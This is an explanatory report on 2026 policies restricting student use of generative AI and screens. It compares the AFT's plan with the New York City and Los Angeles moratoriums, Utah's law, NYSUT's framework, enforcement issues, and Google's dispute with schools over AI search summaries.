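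The closest evidence on young children concerns screens, not AI. In the National Parents Union poll, 75 percent of all parents and 81 percent of those with children in kindergarten through fifth grade wanted a daily limit on screen time at school. Of the parents who wanted a limit, only 1 percent, about a dozen people, would set it at zero. The group presents this as evidence against bans. It is weak evidence on point 1, though, because parents of high school students answered too, and the question counted anything a teacher shows the class on a screen as screen time.

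Teachers were more pessimistic about AI than parents. In the Ipsos poll, 55 percent of teachers said that describing AI as mostly a shortcut for avoiding work fit their views very or extremely well, and only 3 percent said the same of the idea that it helps struggling students catch up. Yet 78 percent agreed that schools should teach students to use AI responsibly. The AFT's plan is compatible with both views because it leaves that teaching mainly to later grades. A ban would also change little in many classrooms, since 56 percent of teachers said their students did not use AI in class at all in an average week.

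### Should parents have a say?

Jones and Beam's complaint that the ten points leave parents out matters most after elementary school. Under the plan, parents would have no right to keep a seventh grader from using a chatbot in English class if a teacher supervises. In elementary school, the ban would already satisfy parents who object to chatbots, but it would overrule those who want their fourth grader to use Khanmigo.

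Jones and Beam make the same complaint about the White House's March policy framework, which doesn't mention parental consent either. They point out that some parents are trying to opt their children out of school software and others have sued the companies behind i-Ready and IXL, two widely used learning programs, for using children's data without parents' consent. In April, Fairplay's coalition complained that some schools gave pupils generative AI without telling their parents, and that some parents who tried to opt out were refused or faced retaliation.

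Weingarten told NBC News before the speech that she was alarmed that more and more parents planned to keep their children off screens at school, so she was not replying to Jones and Beam. She pictured a class divided in half and asked, "How would anybody be able to teach?" The Vermont union raised the same problem. In a class of 24 where six families refuse an AI program, the teacher has to prepare another activity for those six children whenever the others use it. A single rule for the whole class avoids this, which is a good argument for the elementary ban but not for excluding parents from writing the rule.

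Jones would rather have parents and schools work out local rules together. She sits on a technology advisory board at her children's public school in Washington, D.C., and told Klein in April that state laws on classroom technology can be "really heavy-handed." Her approach suits a school with active parents and a willing principal, but it would do less for a child whose parents work evenings and can't attend the meetings.

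Telling parents how the school uses AI would be easier. In the National Parents Union poll, 88 percent said schools should inform parents if their child will use AI, and 84 percent wanted to know how staff use it. For chatbots in general, 81 percent said the law should require a parent's permission before a minor can use one. The AFT could add parental notice to its plan, along with seats for parents on the committees that choose classroom technology, without requiring teachers to prepare two versions of a lesson.

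## What school districts and states have done

On September 2, 2026, the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced that they were keeping pupils away from generative AI for the school year. New York's mayor held a press conference, while some Los Angeles school board members first heard the news in a committee meeting. Both districts go further on AI than the AFT asked, though neither has committed beyond one year.

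### New York City's moratorium

New York City bars software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K, its program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrollment, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also bans companion chatbots in every grade.

New York City Public Schools' published rules for families settle some questions the AFT left open. They restrict only generative AI, so schools can keep a math program that picks from prewritten problems. They also restrict only screens that children use individually, so a first-grade teacher can still show her class a film.

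Through second grade, pupils may not use individual devices. The city recommends no more than 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and no more than 45 in grades 6 to 8. High schools have no limit. Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces complained that after second grade families were getting "only easily ignored recommendations", Klein reported. She is right that the limits are only recommendations, and the city has announced no penalty for exceeding them. They are also fairly generous. Thirty minutes a day is 90 hours over a school year, which equals the highest estimate of the Arizona kindergartner's time on her penguin game.

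The policy has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply to assistive technology in a disabled pupil's formal support plan, such as software that lets a child with cerebral palsy type with her eyes. English learners keep the tools they need, including a translation app the city built, which fills a gap in the AFT's plan. The screen limits also don't apply to tests, remote school days or "centrally approved instruction", a category that includes e-books, coding and simulations. A first grader could still take a reading test on a tablet, which the AFT opposes, and spend a good part of the morning on e-books if the central office had approved them.

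Richard Buery, who heads the antipoverty charity Robin Hood Foundation, called the policy a blanket ban "without exceptions", according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). That is wrong. The moratorium applies only to AI that pupils use, so it seems to allow one of the uses he wanted to protect, in which teachers quickly generate lessons for parents to use at home. It also doesn't cover his other example, educators getting faster feedback on their students' assignments, though the city's separate rule against grading with AI might.

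High school students get some access. All of them must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Students in career programs may use AI tools for that work with a teacher supervising. Up to 50,000 others, about 17 percent of high school students, can join one of five pilots:

| Program | What students do | Expected use per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes |
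| Edia | Solve mathematics problems with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos the teacher chose | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Playlab | Use AI built for an assignment and check its answers for bias | 45 minutes, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI solutions to local problems | One class period |

No school may run pilots in more than five classes, and no student may take part in more than one. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that none of the programs were chatbots, but Gould (2026) reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that some include chatbots that help with reading, mathematics and grammar. Mamdani may have meant general chatbots, since he named ChatGPT and Claude as examples of what the city was keeping out.

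Teachers may still use AI for planning and paperwork, but not for grading, monitoring behavior or deciding whether a pupil moves up a grade. Chalkbeat reported that the city also bars them from using it to develop special education plans. At a union training at the UFT's headquarters in March, a special education teacher was building AI agents to help write those plans. Using such an agent could now break the city's rules. The city also forbids staff to accept free access to software that normally costs money, which could rule out Claude for Teachers unless the district approves it.

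### What the city will know by April

Parents and advocates had asked for a two-year moratorium. Mamdani chose one year and said the city would extend or amend the policy depending on the results. In April 2027, a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, teachers, parents, officials, union representatives and experts is due to recommend what to do next. As of late November, the school system was still forming the coalition, according to its website.

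Even if the coalition starts promptly, it will have trouble judging the moratorium. The ban covers every elementary and middle school, so the city has no similar schools without it for comparison, and all five pilots are in high schools. Mamdani said that, apart from company-sponsored research, he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils. The city could have tested this by letting a random group of elementary schools keep an AI reading tutor for the year. Instead, it will probably have to decide on AI for elementary pupils next summer with little more evidence than it had in September.

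### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school board appears to have acted on screens twice. New York's state teachers' union said on May 31 that Los Angeles had recently moved to ban screens through first grade, while Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, dates the board's unanimous vote for screen limits to June. The board most likely set the direction in the spring and approved the details in June. The ban is described both as "through first grade" and as no screens "until the 2nd grade," which mean the same thing. It ends a year earlier than the AFT's proposed ban, which would also cover second grade.

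Time limits for older pupils rise with age, and these pupils may not browse YouTube or other video sites on their own. The ban for the youngest pupils began with the school year, and the district is phasing in the other limits.

The Los Angeles moratorium on AI is stricter than New York's because it covers every grade. It bars high school students from using chatbots on school laptops, even with a teacher supervising. The AFT's plan would allow supervised use in high school.

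Senior administrators adopted the moratorium without a board vote, in the spirit of the board's June vote on screens. Board member Kelly Gonez had thought the district was still following the previous year's policy, which let older students use AI after lessons on digital responsibility. Another member, Nick Melvoin, didn't object to the moratorium itself but expressed "some discomfort" that such a big step had not come from the board. Administrators could presumably lift the moratorium without a vote, which makes it less secure than the screen limits.

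It also applies only to district-owned devices. The district had no policy in September on pupils' own phones and laptops, although officials said they could track AI use by anyone logged in to a district account. Teachers may still use AI on district devices.

### State laws

Seven of the more than a dozen states that considered laws on school-issued devices and classroom software in 2026 had passed them by early September, according to an EdWeek Market Brief count cited by Klein. The seven include both Republican and Democratic states. Legislators in more than 30 states have proposed over 130 bills on human oversight of AI in schools, according to the AFT's Share My Lesson site, but most bills in state legislatures fail.

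Utah's law is the closest to point 1. It limits screen time most heavily in the early grades. Jones and Beam describe it as a ban from kindergarten through third grade with limited exceptions, which is a year longer than the AFT's proposed ban. Utah schools that give third graders state tests on computers presumably need one of those exceptions.

Utah's restrictions on AI in schools apply mainly to staff. Schools may not use AI to grade students' work or to make high-stakes decisions about their learning. A fourth grader could practice fractions with an AI tutor if her district allowed it, but her teacher could not use AI to grade her quiz. The AFT's proposed elementary ban would prohibit the tutor but would not cover AI grading.

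The opt-out bill that Vermont lawmakers considered would let parents decide, so the rule would vary by child instead of by grade. Unlike the AFT's plan, it would help a seventh grader whose parents object to chatbots, but it would not help a first grader whose parents don't know how long he spends on a tablet.

New York State may act next. Assemblyman Robert Carroll, who chairs the committee on libraries and education technology, has a bill similar to New York City's policy. Three Assembly committees scheduled a hearing on AI in schools late in the year. News 12's *The future of AI in New York's schools* reports that lawmakers expect to debate several bills in the session that begins in January, including the FOCUS Act, which would limit screen time in classrooms. A state law could outlast the city's one-year policy and would also apply in Buffalo and Rochester.

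### The New York affiliate's weaker version

New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), the AFT's state affiliate, announced its own framework on May 31, four days after Weingarten's speech. Its 82-member board called for no individual devices through second grade, even for tests, except for pupils with documented needs such as translation or special education. The board also called for schools to offer paper tests in every grade and for no companion chatbots for children under 16. These positions closely match the AFT's, and NYSUT's exception for translation is clearer (NYSUT, 2026).

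NYSUT asks for much less on AI than the AFT does. It would ban student-facing AI only through second grade. From third through eighth grade, it opposes only AI that is not "educationally based" and wants an educator to supervise students' use of AI that is. Khanmigo is educational, so a fourth grader could use it with supervision. The AFT's largest demand on AI would make her wait at least another year, and New York City doesn't allow her to use it until high school.

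| | AFT plan | New York City | Los Angeles | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual screens | None through 2nd grade | None through 2nd; advice on daily time through 8th | None through 1st; maximum times after that | Heavy limits through 3rd |
| AI that pupils use | None in elementary school; supervised later | No generative AI through 8th; limited in high school | No generative AI in any grade, on district devices | No general ban |
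| AI that teachers use | Allowed | Allowed, but not for grading or decisions about pupils | Allowed | Not for grading or high-stakes decisions |
| Exceptions | Disabilities and other compelling needs, for screens only | Disabilities, English learners, tests, approved lessons | None announced for AI | Limited, for screens |
| Duration | No end date | 2026–27 school year | AI: 2026–27 school year; screens: no end date announced | No end date announced |
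| Force | Union policy, binding on nobody | District rule; daily caps are advice | Screens: board vote; AI: administrators' order | State law |

The city bans are short, which matters because both districts have reconsidered earlier bans. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

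### Enforcing the bans

New York City said it would switch off the AI features in about 38 products, or drop a product if its AI could not be removed. Officials had not published the list when the school year began, but they named two examples. One was the reading tutor Amira, which 222 of the city's roughly 1,600 schools use. The company asked the city what the policy meant for it, and it is unclear how much of Amira would remain with the AI turned off. The other was a reading curriculum from the publisher HMH. HMH replied that its elementary program had no student-facing AI.

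Schools probably have more AI products than those 38. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledged to Gould that other AI tools might already be in schools, partly because companies add AI to existing software through updates. He wants vendors to tell the city when they do. The city surveyed its schools about AI use but declined to release the results, Chalkbeat reported.

The city has more control over new purchases. It froze them for nearly two months over the summer, and requests under $25,000 now go through an extra review by technology, legal and contract staff. Officials warned principals that the review would take time. It should catch some chatbots before they reach a classroom, but it doesn't help with programs that schools have already bought.

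When reporters asked about enforcement in classrooms, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to comply, according to the New York City Mayor's Office transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). In a union statement, UFT president Michael Mulgrew supported the screen rules but said the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered". He wanted the city to demand safeguards from the companies instead of leaving teachers to work out afterward whether the software was allowed.

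Education officials treat cheating with AI as plagiarism, with penalties for pupils that range from a meeting with parents to suspension. They have not announced a penalty for schools that keep using a banned program.

Some of the difficulty is technical. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) quotes Victor Lee, a Stanford professor who studies AI in education, as saying that generative AI is now "hard to disentangle" from ordinary software, where it can suggest the next word in an email or lay out a slide. Clancy called it "a lazy argument" to say that AI is everywhere, so schools shouldn't try to limit it. Both are partly right. A district can block a chatbot that writes essays without deciding whether a slide template counts as AI, but it will keep meeting cases its rule doesn't address.

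### Google's switch

Google Search has been the hardest of these cases because it shows AI-written summaries. Los Angeles at first told pupils not to interact with the summaries, but this was unlikely to work because children see the answer before they can decide to ignore it. New York's ban, read strictly, also covers the summaries, since they are generative AI that pupils see.

The dispute with Google began in August, when the company added its Gemini chatbot to Google Classroom, which many schools use to assign and collect work. Pupils could use the chatbot to make flashcards or get help with writing. Education Week reported that the Gemini tab appeared only where a district had already given pupils access to Gemini or a related product. But the tab arrived without the vetting that schools usually do before giving pupils a new tool.

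In early November, Google announced that in the coming months it will turn off Gemini and its search tools by default for elementary and secondary schools. Administrators will have to turn on the ones they want, an arrangement that *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) describes as an on/off switch. For Gemini, this is close to what the AFT would want, because second graders will no longer get access simply because their district never considered AI.

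But Google will not offer schools its search engine without AI. Chris Phillips, a Google vice president, said search and AI were "deeply integrated" and that pupils in schools that ban AI would lose search, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Jodi Carreon, who runs the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, was excited when she first read about the switch, but she later told NPR that parents were "very angry" (*Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, 2026). Gould (2026) reported in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* that Mamdani accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools.

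Once the switch arrives, New York City could turn on Google Search for fifth graders and break its own moratorium, or leave it off and send them to another search engine. It could also look for a way to remove the summaries.

Los Angeles has already removed Google's AI search summaries from district devices. Parents complained at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday, November 13, and the summaries were gone by Monday. The district did not announce the change. It later called the change temporary and did not explain how it had removed the summaries, though it probably used another company's filter. Fairfax County, Virginia, has developed its own plug-ins to remove them. These fixes show that schools can, for now, offer search without AI summaries whatever Google prefers, but Google could change its product and break the fixes.

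Replacing Google altogether would be much harder. Many pupils work on Chromebooks, write in Google's documents, and submit assignments through Google Classroom. Yet New York and Los Angeles together teach about 1.4 million pupils, and Google has already changed its plans for Gemini once since they announced their bans. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reported that by December 1, resistance was growing among district leaders and policymakers elsewhere. Axios reported in September that candidates for Chicago's school board had been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium on generative AI. The pledge doesn't bind the board, and most teachers would find three years a long time to go without a search engine they rely on.

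### Did New York adopt the union's framework?

When the union announced its agreement with Microsoft in September, Weingarten said New York City was "adopting our framework" by banning screens and AI for younger pupils. The AFT release also lists Los Angeles and NYSUT as having adopted a "similar framework".

New York's policy resembles the first two of the ten points. It has the same grade limit for devices, and its rules on AI and companion chatbots cover more grades than the AFT asked for. It differs in allowing tests on screens, covering only generative AI and expiring after a year. "Similar" is a fair description, but "adopting our framework" also suggests that the city got the idea from the union, which the order of events makes doubtful, at least for AI.

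| 2026 | In New York |
|---|---|
| March 24 | The city issues guidance allowing some uses of AI; parents call for a moratorium |
| April 16 | Campaigners take a petition for a two-year moratorium to City Hall |
| April 27 | Samuels halts plans for an AI-focused high school |
| **May 27** | **Weingarten's speech** |
| May 31 | NYSUT announces its framework |
| June 10 | News of a letter to the mayor from 29 of the 51 City Council members, criticizing the guidance |
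| July | Samuels asks principals to stop buying educational software |
| September 2 | The city announces the moratorium |

The demand for a moratorium was about two months old when Weingarten spoke. News 12 had reported it the day New York City Public Schools (2026) released the March guidance. Nearly 2,000 parents, teachers and others connected with the schools had signed the April petition, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (2026). Samuels was also rethinking the policy around the time of the speech. According to a story published days afterward and reposted as Spill's *New York teachers union calls for aggressive limits on AI and screens*, he had "recently" called AI the "most invasive technology that we’ve seen".

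Pressure continued after the speech, but much of it built on existing complaints. According to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026), the council members objected that the March guidance had not involved parents and teachers enough or dealt properly with privacy. Chalkbeat's *Chancellor calls for pause on software purchases* connects the summer freeze to the backlash against AI and the city's unfinished rules.

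City officials mostly credited parents and community organizers for the policy. Mamdani thanked Samuels for leading the work and said the policy reflected what parents, students and educators had told the city since March. Council member Rita Joseph told parents and advocates, "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened." Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez called the policy a testament to parent and community organizing. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, also refers to the parent organizing "that forced it". Weingarten came up at the press conference only when a reporter asked why the teachers' union was absent. Mamdani replied that the policy had broad coalition support and that Weingarten had issued a statement supporting it that morning.

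Politicians have reason to flatter parents, who vote, so this doesn't rule out private influence. The union's claim is more plausible for screens than for AI. The April petition was about AI, and New York's device ban runs through second grade, as the AFT and NYSUT proposed, while the Los Angeles ban ends a year earlier. The unions may have affected that choice. But state tests begin in third grade, increasingly on computers, and Chalkbeat gives this as one reason districts start allowing devices then, so the city could have chosen second grade without the unions' influence.

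Los Angeles is weaker evidence of the AFT's influence. Parents and teachers there had pressed the school board for more than a year, and the board's first action on screens probably came before the speech. Administrators later linked the AI moratorium to the board's vote on screens.

The speech's influence is clearest at NYSUT, whose president, Melinda Person, said that Weingarten had outlined "a vision we are proud to stand behind". The board accepted Weingarten's rule on screens, but even NYSUT limited the ban on student-facing AI to about the first half of elementary school.
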